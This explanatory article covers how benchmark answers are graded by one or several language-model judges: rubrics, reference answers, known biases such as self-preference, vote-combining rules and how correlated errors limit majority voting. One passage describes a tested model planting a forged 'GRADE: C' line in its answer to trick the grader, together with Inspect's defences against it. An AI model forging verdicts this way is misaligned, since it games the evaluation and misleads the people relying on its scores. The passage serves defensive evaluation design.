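# Grading open-ended answers by majority vote of several language models, and how the choice of judges affects benchmark scores

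## What does it mean for a language model to grade an answer?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, with a fixed set of tasks and a rule for turning a model's answers into a score. A short program can mark single letters or numbers against a key, but it usually cannot mark free text, so the people who run benchmarks often give that job to another language model, the judge. The judge receives a question, a model's answer and some guidance on what a good answer contains, and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail. In the simplest case, the benchmark score is the share of answers that pass. Some benchmarks send every answer to a panel of several different judges and record the verdict that more than half of them reach.

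Marking is part of how a benchmark measures ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability that can't be observed directly. GSM8K, for instance, represents multi-step mathematical reasoning with grade-school word problems, and marks answers by whether they exactly match the right number. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, 17.1% used language models as judges and 13.0% used human ratings. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and the share using judges has probably grown since. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in its *Best Practice* guidance (2026) that automated grading, often by a language model, is increasingly central to how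 organisations compare AI systems.

### Why not search for the right words, or ask people?

A benchmark might ask "Why does bread dough rise?", with the reference answer that yeast produces carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. If a tested model replies "The yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and releases gas, which stays in the dough as bubbles", it is right, but a program that searches for "carbon dioxide" would mark it wrong. The same program would accept "Dough absorbs carbon dioxide from the air as it warms", which is false. Adding "gas" to the accepted words would make the program accept the correct answer, but also more wrong ones.

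*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, describes a similar real case. A model named the correct category of software weakness while reasoning, then contradicted itself and never settled on an answer. A search for the right string would have marked it correct. Fixed search patterns have trouble even with multiple-choice tests, because models phrase their choice in so many ways. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, such a pattern failed to find any answer 47.4% of the time for a small Llama 3 model and 1.3% of the time for the largest Gemma 3 model. That gap at least partly reflects how the two models format their replies, so the score mixes formatting with knowledge.

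Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. They give partial credit for shared wording rather than shared meaning, so the nonsensical answer about carbon dioxide would score fairly well.

People can grade free text, and their ratings remain the standard for checking model judges, but human grading is hard to scale. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) call it "exceptionally slow and costly" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. RAND, the US research organisation, lists costly human grading and naive automatic metrics as the two usual bottlenecks in open-ended testing. The cybersecurity audit covered 48,662 questions and ten models, which makes 486,620 answers to grade, plus another 48,662 for each additional model. At one minute per answer, grading the ten models' answers would take one person about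 8,100 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

Many questions also need an expert to grade the answers. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used five LLM judges to test an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They call their findings preliminary because no dental hygiene expert had graded any of the responses when they published.

### One grading call, step by step

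Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows how the parts fit together. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading* page, the program fills a template with the question, the answer, a criterion and some instructions, sends the result to the judge, and then searches the judge's reply for a grade. The criterion can be a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer for comparison, or a rubric, meaning written criteria for what a good answer must contain. It can also hold both, as in this version of the bread example:

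| Part of the call | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does bread dough rise? |
| Answer to grade | The yeast feeds on sugars in the flour and releases gas, which stays in the dough as bubbles. |
| Reference answer | Yeast produces carbon dioxide, and the dough traps it. |
| Rubric | The answer must name yeast as the source of the gas and explain that the dough holds the gas in. |
| Instructions | Compare the answer with the reference answer and the rubric. Explain briefly, then finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. |
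| Judge's reply | The answer names yeast and explains the trapped bubbles. It does not name the gas, but the rubric does not require that. GRADE: C |
| Program's record | Pass |

A stricter judge could read the same material and fail the answer for leaving out carbon dioxide. The instructions don't rule this out, and gaps like this probably cause a lot of disagreement between judges.

The judge receives everything as one stretch of text, so the tested model could write a line such as "GRADE: C" in its answer to try to get the program to record that grade. Inspect has two main defences. It puts a random code on the markers around each part, and generates the code only after the tested model has answered, so the model cannot include it in a forged marker. It also reads only the last grade in the judge's reply, because the judge may have copied an earlier one from the answer.

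A program that reads a judge's verdict by searching for the word "correct" will also find it inside "incorrect", and so count every fail as a pass. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a study of models that back down under pushback, avoids this by matching whole words only. Some replies contain no verdict that a program can read. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much judges vary from run to run, the program could not read about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts. Once the researchers forced the judges' output into a fixed format, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

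UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* treats the judge as part of the measuring instrument, so an unreadable verdict is a missing measurement, not evidence about the tested model. Inspect leaves that answer out of the average. With one pass, one fail and one unreadable verdict, the score is one out of two, or 50%. This is sensible, but a score can then rest on fewer answers than the benchmark has questions, and if a judge's format errors cluster on difficult answers, the average will be inaccurate.

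### Verdicts, scores and comparisons

The simplest way to grade an answer is pass or fail. Some benchmarks add a third verdict for answers that make no real attempt. The usual example is SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. *Cortex* (2026) includes a version of SimpleQA's grading prompt, which supplies the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and requires a single letter: A for correct, B for incorrect, or C for not attempted. C covers refusals and answers too vague to contain a claim.

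The third verdict matters because it affects the score. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised edition of the test, takes the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those the model attempted. If a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right, the shares are 60% and 75%, and the score is 66.7%. If a different judge decides that ten of the twenty non-attempts were wrong answers, the second share falls to 66.7% and the score to 63.2%, although the model's responses are the same. *SimpleQA Verified* had one judge grade the same responses ten times, with its randomness increased, to find those on which its verdict varied. For some of these, the uncertainty was about whether the model had attempted an answer.

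A judge can also give a numerical score, for example from 1 to 10, or compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that comparison can pick up small differences that a score would miss, but that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs per question, and fifty make 1,225. Comparing every model with a single baseline reduces that number. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes Chatbot Arena Hard, which did this with 500 difficult prompts and a baseline from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Scoring answers one at a time requires no pairs, but Zheng and colleagues expected scores to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, because each judge applies its own standard for what counts as a 7.

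Judges can also rank several answers, select from a set of options or write critiques, according to *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). Pass/fail verdicts are the most convenient for a majority vote because each judge has one vote.

### With and without a reference answer

Whether the judge is given a correct answer seems to matter more than whether it gives a verdict or a score. Without one, it has to work out the answer itself, and the answer it is grading can mislead it. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem first, within the same prompt, cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then showing it that solution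 as the reference, cut them to 3. GPT-4's own solution could therefore serve as the reference in place of a human key, and it helped that GPT-4 had produced it without seeing the answers under review.

The effect persists in current judges, which are far better at mathematics than GPT-4. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) used six judge configurations of two recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, to grade the same answers to twelve Taiwanese exam questions under three conditions. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. A value of 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

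| What the judges received | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and detailed criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges disagree much more and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks. Without either, judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out themselves, but they mostly could not on questions that required the official answer. No human graded the answers, so the study shows how consistent the judges were with each other, not whether they were right. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared judges with human graders and found that judges with a reference answer measured models' abilities more accurately than judges without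 one.

Many open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay, have no single correct answer to give the judge, and a rubric is the best available substitute. It is less clear how well rubrics work. In Lin's study, the judges scored all six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another even with a 26-level rubric, so either the essays were that similar or the judges could not tell them apart.

### Where the practice came from

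Several groups tried language models as graders in early 2023. That June, Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study, which gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six chat models. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between two humans.

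This is the source of the often-repeated claim that judges match human preferences more than 80% of the time. That figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, where random choice would give 33%. Agreement also varied with the models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. The study measured which of two chat replies people preferred, not whether an answer was correct. The result made model grading respectable, but it does not show that any particular judge is reliable on any particular benchmark today. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check their judges against human ratings on a representative sample each time.

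### Known biases, and the case for a second judge

Zheng and colleagues also described most of the biases that researchers still worry about, and later surveys such as *Deep Research* (2025) repeat and extend the list.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of models in its family. *Play Favorites* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that judges tend to give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, which may be part of the cause. In Inspect, the tested model grades itself if the user names no judge, so it is easy to run into this problem by accident.

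Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. It affects comparisons between answers, and the standard remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by padding lists with reworded copies of the items already in them.

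Style bias is a preference for a certain manner of writing, whatever the content.

The size of these biases depends heavily on the judge and the task. Lin, for example, found neither length bias nor self-preference among judges that had a rubric, though the test for self-preference was weak because there was only one model per family.

Bias of this sort is the main reason to use more than one judge. Asking the same judge three times can average out random variation, but a judge that favours its own family will do so all three times. Judges from different companies may have different biases, and a vote can then cancel some of them. In the bread example, one judge that insists on the words "carbon dioxide" is outvoted by two that do not. *Replacing Judges with Juries* was an early proposal to use a panel of diverse models instead of a single large judge, and the International Network now suggests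 that evaluators consider several judges. Lin makes the more modest argument that a second judge, though it did not raise average reliability, was an inexpensive protection against an unlucky choice of the first. Both arguments depend on the judges making different mistakes. If all three members of a panel favour long answers, they will unanimously pass the same padded answer.

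## How is a panel of judges set up, and how are its votes combined?

Setting up a panel involves choosing the judges, writing their instructions and fixing a rule for combining their verdicts. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that Microsoft uses to test how well AI systems answer questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts split each reference answer into small claims, about 45 per question in the harder of the benchmark's two parts. The three judges are GPT-5.4 Thinking from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic. For each claim, every judge decides separately whether the tested system's answer states it. A claim passes if at least two judges pass it, and the benchmark score is the share of claims that pass.

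### Which judges, and how many?

With pass/fail verdicts, three judges can't tie. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to be wrong about the same answers. According to *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), averaging the scores of n judges reduces random error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would, where r is the error correlation between any two judges. *RoPoLL* reports that r is typically between 0.3 and 0.7. At r = 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, nine are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2.

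Designers usually pick judges from different companies in the hope of lowering that correlation and reducing the effect of self-preference. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used judges from three companies in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* because they found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

A mixed panel reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. Microsoft tested GPT-5.5 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so every tested system had a judge from the same model family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own answers. Gemini was the strictest judge and the Gemini system came last, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism, but Gemini could still have graded its own answers a little less strictly than the others.

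If judges are barred from grading their own family, each company's model faces a different panel. In Microsoft's data, Claude passed 63.5% of claims, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini passed 41.7%. If the score were the average of the two remaining judges, Google's system would face Claude and GPT-5.4, which pass 58.6% on average, while Anthropic's would face GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which pass 47.7%. Assuming each judge is equally strict with every system, Google's would gain an 11-point advantage unrelated to the quality of its answers, which seems worse than the bias the exclusion is meant to remove.

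A cleaner solution is to use only judges from companies whose models are not in the test. But the companies with the strongest potential judges are often the ones whose models people most want to test.

### Instructions and settings

Microsoft gives all three judges the same prompt, which contains the question, one claim and the tested system's answer. The prompt omits the Office file because experts have already checked the claim against the file. The judge only has to decide whether the answer states the claim, which is much easier than deciding whether the answer is right.

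The prompt can instead be tuned for each judge. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven templates on 402 responses that people had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate, and kept the best template for each judge. GPT-4o passed 98% of the inaccurate responses with a template based on SimpleQA's, but only 32% with one that made it label every sentence separately. The second template also made it fail more of the accurate responses, 17% instead of 1%. A shared prompt is simpler and easier to report, but some of the panel's disagreement may then arise because the prompt suits some judges better than others.

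The rubric matters too, and more elaborate rubrics are often worse. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways of presenting the same grading task to a judge. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, the report's strongest judge overall. Each figure is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

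| How the judge received the rubric | School essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA-ordering task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rubric, in one call | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rubric rewritten in more detail by a model | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| One call for each item on the rubric | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Weighted sub-criteria written by a model | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
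| Prompt tuned by software on artificial examples | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The original rubric was best or close to best everywhere. Rewriting it did not increase the error on essays, but more than quadrupled it on harmful requests. Dev and colleagues suspect that the rewriting added noise and that the tuned prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely. They tested five judges individually, not as a panel, and all were non-reasoning models now well behind the best available. The finding that extra structure can hurt may not apply to newer judges, but it is a good reason to test a complicated rubric against a simple one before using it.

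Grading one claim at a time probably works better for Microsoft than weighted sub-criteria did for RAND because experts write Microsoft's claims and revise them when judges cannot apply them consistently. A model wrote RAND's sub-criteria. One of Microsoft's early claims was "Defines attack surface properly", which left each judge to decide what counts as proper. The revised version requires the answer to say that any device able to log in to the organisation's resources is part of the attack surface. Another claim gave two reasons why a form of carbon storage removes less carbon than it might seem to. An answer with only one of the reasons would have divided the judges, so the experts split the claim in two. Grading item by item may also help weaker judges. On the biology questions, it cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, from 0.263 to 0.155.

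Finally, the judges' settings have to stay fixed. The main one used to be temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and RAND set it to zero. Many reasoning models don't allow this, but they often have a setting for how long they reason. Microsoft runs GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort and Claude at its default. Some randomness remains, but when Microsoft's panel graded the same responses three times, the standard deviation of the scores was at most 0.18 percentage points. This is partly because each score is based on 5,414 claims, so random errors mostly cancel. Scores on a benchmark with 50 questions would vary much more.

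### Five ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose three judges grade four answers, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Their verdicts are 111, 110, 100 and 100, always listing the judges in the same order. The benchmark score depends on the rule:

| Rule | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | An answer passes if more than half of the judges pass it. The first two answers pass. | 2/4 = 50% |
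| Average of pass rates | Each judge's pass rate counts equally. The rates are 100%, 50% and 25%. | 175/3 = 58% |
| Unanimity to pass | An answer passes only if every judge passes it. Only the first passes. | 1/4 = 25% |
| Unanimity to fail | An answer fails only if every judge fails it. All four pass. | 4/4 = 100% |

These scores are all valid, but they measure different things. Readers can therefore learn little from a panel's score unless the benchmark's makers publish the rule for combining votes.

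Majority vote gives every answer a clear verdict, but treats a 2–1 decision the same as a 3–0 decision. Averaging the votes keeps that difference, so an answer passed by two of three judges earns two-thirds of a point. But averaging does not settle whether that answer is right, and a change in any judge's strictness directly changes the score. If one of three judges starts passing an additional 9% of all answers, the average rises by 3 points. Under majority vote, the same change affects the score only on answers where the other two judges disagree.

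The fourth common rule is a single veto. With pass/fail verdicts, letting any judge veto a pass is the same as requiring unanimity to pass, but the two rules differ when there are more than two possible verdicts. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied judges that had to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, is insufficient, or conflicts. On one fact-checking dataset, a three-judge panel chose "supports" or "refutes" in 27 cases where the evidence conflicted. In 14 of these, all three judges made the same mistake, so no rule for combining their verdicts could have helped. In the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had chosen neither.

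The study then tested a veto: the panel could take a side only if no judge reported a conflict. This caught 89% of the conflicting cases, but accuracy on the clear-cut cases was 67%, compared with 78% for a baseline that took a direct verdict. A veto makes sense if missing a problem is much worse than a false alarm, as when screening for dangerous advice. For an ordinary benchmark, it gives too much influence to the judge that reports conflicts most often.

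For numerical scores, a panel can take the median, which is the middle score when they are sorted. If three judges give an answer 7, 8 and 1, the average is 5.3 and the median is 7. Majority vote is the same rule applied to ones and zeros. For example, the median of 1, 1 and 0 is 1.

When three judges differ only in strictness, the majority verdict is always that of the middle judge. In the four-answer example, the first judge passes every answer that the second passes, and the second passes every answer that the third passes, so the second judge alone would give the same verdicts as the panel.

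Something close to this happened on Microsoft's panel. Claude and GPT-5.4 disagreed on 11.1% of claims, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on 14.0%, and Claude and Gemini on 22.0%. Each 2–1 split counts as a disagreement for two of the three pairs, so the panel split on half the sum of these rates, or about 23.6% of claims. Claude and Gemini both disagreed with GPT-5.4 on only about 1.6% of claims (23.6% minus 22.0%), so GPT-5.4 alone would have given the panel's verdict on about 98%.

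The panel added little to its middle judge, GPT-5.4, but nobody knew beforehand which judge would be in the middle. Had Microsoft picked Claude alone, the overall pass rate would have been about 10 points higher than with GPT-5.4, and with Gemini alone it would have been about 12 points lower. This is a better argument for the panel than the one Shaik and colleagues make, which is that no judge is redundant because any two would leave 11% to 22% of claims undecided. That is true of pairs, but it doesn't address using GPT-5.4 alone.

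### Ties, refusals and unreadable verdicts

A panel with an even number of judges needs a rule for ties. A tie can count as a fail, a pass or half a point, or another judge can be called to break it. For example, if Microsoft had used only Claude and Gemini, they would have tied on 22% of claims, and counting those ties as passes instead of fails would have raised the score by 22 points.

Adding a fourth judge to a panel of three also changes the standard, even if that judge is no stricter than the others. If an answer must win more than half the votes, it needs two votes from a panel of three and three from a panel of four.

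An odd-sized panel can still fail to reach a majority if there are three possible verdicts. With SimpleQA's options, one judge on a panel of three might choose "correct", another "incorrect" and the third "not attempted". The designers need to decide in advance how to handle such ties, since a program may otherwise take whichever verdict comes first in its list.

A panel can also end up with an even number of votes when a judge refuses to grade an answer or returns a verdict that the program cannot read. A careless default for handling these cases can change the grade. Suppose three judges return a pass, a fail and an unreadable verdict. If the program records the unreadable verdict as 0, meaning fail, the answer fails by two votes to one. If it drops the verdict, the panel is tied. If it asks the judge again, the answer might pass.

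Acharya and colleagues describe grading programs that replace refusals and malformed replies with a fixed value such as 0. Across 13 judges, they found that the program could not parse 0.6% of replies on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but the rate reached 33% for the smallest judge. For example, a panel might combine that judge with two others to grade answers that all deserve to pass. If the other two pass every answer but the program records a third of the smallest judge's verdicts as fails, that judge's pass rate falls from 100% to 67% and the panel's average falls to 89%, while a majority vote still gives 100%. If the other two judges disagree on an answer, however, the false fail decides the vote.

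A zero can also help the tested model. On the harmful-request test in RAND's study, 0 means that the tested model refused to do something harmful. If a judge refuses to read the exchange and the program records 0, the tested model gets credit for a refusal it may never have made. Judges are likely to refuse most often on the most dangerous material, where a wrong score matters most.

UK AISI treats an unreadable verdict as missing, which is a better starting point, but a panel also needs a way to replace the missing verdict. A sensible procedure would be to ask the same judge again a fixed number of times, then ask a named reserve judge, and leave the answer out if that also fails. Whatever the procedure, the benchmark's makers should report how many verdicts were missing for each judge and each tested model.

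### The original FACTS Grounding procedure

Not every well-known panel combines its judgments by vote. In December 2024 Google launched FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of whether models stick to a document they are given. It had 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to about 20,000 words, a request such as summarising part of it, and an instruction to use only that document. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) lists the judges as Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The leaderboard has since changed its judges, but the original procedure still usefully illustrates two combining rules in one benchmark.

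The judges first checked whether a response was eligible, meaning that it made a reasonable attempt at the request. Without this check, a model could avoid errors by saying very little. For example, if asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The judges ruled a response ineligible only if all three agreed.

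The judges then checked grounding, marking a response accurate only if the document supported every claim that needed support. Each judge's score was the percentage of responses it marked accurate, with ineligible responses counted as inaccurate. The final score was the average of the three judges' scores across the public and private examples.

The eligibility check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and changed which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental fell from 85.6% to 83.6% and moved into first place.

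Requiring unanimity for a disqualification was probably wise, because the judges were not very good at assessing eligibility. Jacovi and colleagues measured them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 here and gives equal weight to performance on each of the two verdicts, even if one is rare. With the best templates, the judges scored 70 to 71 on grounding but only 55 to 61 on eligibility. If a single judge could have disqualified a response, many acceptable responses would have been rejected.

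Averaging avoided ties and kept information about disagreement, but it did not produce one overall verdict per response. As a check, the researchers also ranked the tested models separately for each judge on each half of the examples, then merged the six rankings with a Condorcet method, which compares the models head to head. The merged ranking was identical to the one from the average scores.

### Calling a third judge only to break a tie

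*CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) proposes a way to save money when three judges grade free-text answers to factual questions as pass or fail. Two judges grade every answer, and a third grades only those on which they disagree, since its vote cannot change the result when the first two agree. The result is the same as that of a full three-judge vote, provided that the third judge would give the same verdicts in both setups.

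The saving depends on how often the first two judges disagree. If they disagree on a fraction d of answers, the method needs 2 + d calls per answer instead of 3. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, used Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B as the first two judges and GPT-3.5-turbo as the third. Disagreement reached 20.3% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 44.3% on FreshQA, which asks about recent events. Even at those rates, the method would save 27% and 19% of the calls. On Microsoft's benchmark, starting with Claude and GPT-5.4 would cut the calls needed to grade one full set of answers from 16,242 to about 11,400 without changing the score.

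The savings in money may be larger, because the third judge can be a more expensive model. Badshah and Sajjad report chance-corrected agreement with the majority of three human graders for 16 combinations of four tested models and four sets of questions. In all 16, the combined verdicts agreed with the human majority more closely than any single judge did. The judges in that study are now very old, and the next section discusses whether voting improves accuracy in general.

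CLEV collects less information than a full vote. Its third judge grades only disputed answers, so CLEV can't provide an average of the three pass rates or a fair measure of that judge's strictness, which would be useful if the judge later had to be replaced. CLEV also can't catch mistakes that the first two judges share, although a full vote wouldn't overturn those either.

### What one broken judge can do

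RoPoLL, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is about panels that average numerical scores. Acharya and colleagues assume that each judge usually gives a score that is right on average, but sometimes breaks and gives an arbitrary one. To find how far off the panel's score is on average, multiply each judge's probability of breaking by its average error when broken, then average the results across judges. If a broken judge can be wrong by any amount, this error can be arbitrarily large, however many judges are on the panel.

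Suppose an answer deserves 7 out of 10. Two judges give it 7, but the third returns 700 because of a formatting fault. The average is 238, while the median is still 7. With a hundred judges, the same fault would raise the average by only about 7 points, but a larger faulty score could still raise it as much as before.

One broken judge can shift an average score without limit if the program accepts scores outside the scale, but the danger is usually smaller. If the program rejects such scores and the broken judge returns 0 instead, the average of three judges falls from 7 to 4.7, which is a serious but bounded error. With pass/fail verdicts, one judge out of three can move the average by at most 33 points.

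RoPoLL keeps the panel but replaces the average with the geometric median, which applies when judges rate several qualities at once. Each judge's scores define a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A program can find it by starting at the average and giving each judge a weight of one divided by its distance from that point, so distant judges get little weight. The program then computes the weighted average and repeats the process from there until the result stops changing.

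Suppose an answer deserves 2.5 out of 5 for both accuracy and clarity. Two judges give it (2, 2) and (3, 3), and a third, broken judge gives it (0, 5).

| Rule | Accuracy | Clarity | Distance from the right scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.18 |
| Separate median for each quality | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Geometric median | 2.21 | 2.79 | 0.41 |

The separate medians do worse because 0 and 5 are each possible on their own scales, and only their combination is far from the other judges' scores.

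In tests with 13 openly available judges, the researchers replaced some scores with deliberate errors. The geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the average when the errors were random combinations of the highest and lowest scores, and up to a thousand times more accurate when they were enormous outliers. With ordinary, balanced noise, the average was better. The researchers corrupted up to 50% of the scores, far above the rate at which most judges naturally give unreadable replies, so the typical benefit is probably modest.

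The method also requires most of the judges to be reliable, so two faulty judges on a panel of three are enough to make it fail. For a single pass/fail verdict, it gives the same result as a majority vote, because the geometric median of three ones and zeros is the value that appears most often.

### A panel, or one judge asked repeatedly?

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of AI models for education, replaces the panel with one model, Qwen3.6, which grades each open-ended answer nine times, and takes the most common verdict. The team chose Qwen3.6 from five candidates by comparing each candidate's scores with those of three experts on 300 responses. Its chance-corrected agreement with the experts was 0.825, close to the 0.856 that the experts reached with one another. None of the nine tested models belonged to the Qwen family, so self-preference was not a concern.

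Repeating a judge's call and taking the majority vote makes its verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If a judge passes a certain answer 60% of the time, a majority of nine independent calls will pass it 73% of the time. This reduces the chance of error if the answer should pass, but increases it if the answer should fail. Repetition has little effect when the settings make the judge give nearly the same reply each time.

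The value of repeated calls to the same judge depends on how much of the error is random. On Microsoft's benchmark, random variation in the grading moved the score by less than a fifth of a point, while the gap between the most lenient and the strictest judge was almost 22 points, so calling one of those judges nine times would have been a poor use of money. Repeated calls make more sense for ELBench, because some of its tests contain few items and its judge had been checked against experts.

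A panel can also help choose a single judge. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, had five judges sort the same 120 responses by the strategy the model had used. DeepSeek-v3.2 matched the majority of the other judges on 84% of them, more than any other judge, so it became the main grader. The researchers decided against pooling the judges' labels because some judges used certain categories much more often than other judges did. They later had a second judge, GLM-5.2, grade the responses and found a broadly similar pattern. Choosing the most typical judge is cheaper than ELBench's method because it needs no human ratings, but a judge can also agree with the others because it makes the same mistakes.

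## Is a majority vote more accurate than one good judge?

A majority vote is usually not much more accurate than one good judge. In recent tests, it has mostly beaten the average member of its panel, but it has rarely beaten the best member by more than about a point and has sometimes scored several points lower. This is mainly because language models tend to misjudge the same answers.

### Condorcet's argument

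The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who asked in 1785 how likely a jury's majority is to be right. Suppose three judges each give the right verdict with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is 0.80, this probability is 0.896. It rises to 0.942 with five such judges and 0.980 with nine.

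According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), adding judges two at a time (to avoid ties) never makes a majority vote less accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of judges grows. This assumes that exactly one of two options is correct, that every judge has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that the judges' errors are independent.

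If the judges are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Judges of unequal accuracy are a more common problem. With one judge that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The best judge would be more accurate alone, because the other two outvote it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

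The least realistic assumption is that judges make mistakes independently. Judges on a panel can make the same mistakes even though they don't see each other's verdicts, because they read the same prompt and reference answer, and their training data overlaps. If the reference answer is wrong, all three judges will probably mark the same correct answer as wrong.

### How shared mistakes weaken a vote

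In a hypothetical benchmark, 80% of the answers are easy to grade and 20% are misleading. Each judge is right on 95% of the easy answers and 20% of the misleading ones, or 80% overall. Within each group, the judges' errors are independent. A majority of three is right on 99.3% of the easy answers but only 10.4% of the misleading ones, or 81.5% overall. Five judges get 81.1%, and a very large panel gets 80%, because it is right on every easy answer and wrong on every misleading one.

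In this example, any two judges are both wrong on 13% of answers. They would both be wrong on 4% if their errors were independent, and on 20% if they always made the same mistakes. The error correlation is the excess over 4% divided by the largest possible excess, which is (13 − 4) / (20 − 4), or 0.56.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a smoother version of the same idea, the beta-binomial model. Instead of two groups of answers, it gives each answer its own probability q that a judge will grade it correctly. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. If p is the judges' average accuracy and ρ is the error correlation, then:

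- s = 1/ρ − 1
- α = ps
- β = (1 − p)s

With p = 0.80 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.429, α is 0.343 and β is 0.086. Let q be the probability that a judge grades a given answer correctly. Because α and β are so small, q is close to 0 or 1 for most answers, and the three judges are usually all right or all wrong. For a single answer, a majority of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, as in Condorcet's argument. Averaging this over all answers requires the averages of q² and q³. The average of q² is p(α + 1)/(s + 1), or 0.752. Multiplying that by (α + 2)/(s + 2) gives the average of q³, which is 0.7255. The majority is therefore right with probability 3 × 0.752 − 2 × 0.7255, or about 0.805. Two extra judges raise accuracy by half a percentage point, compared with almost ten points if the judges made errors independently.

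The same calculation for other correlations, again with judges that are right 80% of the time, gives:

| Error correlation | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.896 | 0.942 |
| 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.872 |
| 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.821 |
| 0.7 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

A majority vote loses most of its advantage over a single judge once the correlation between the judges' errors reaches 0.5. Above that level, a fourth and fifth judge are hardly worth paying for.

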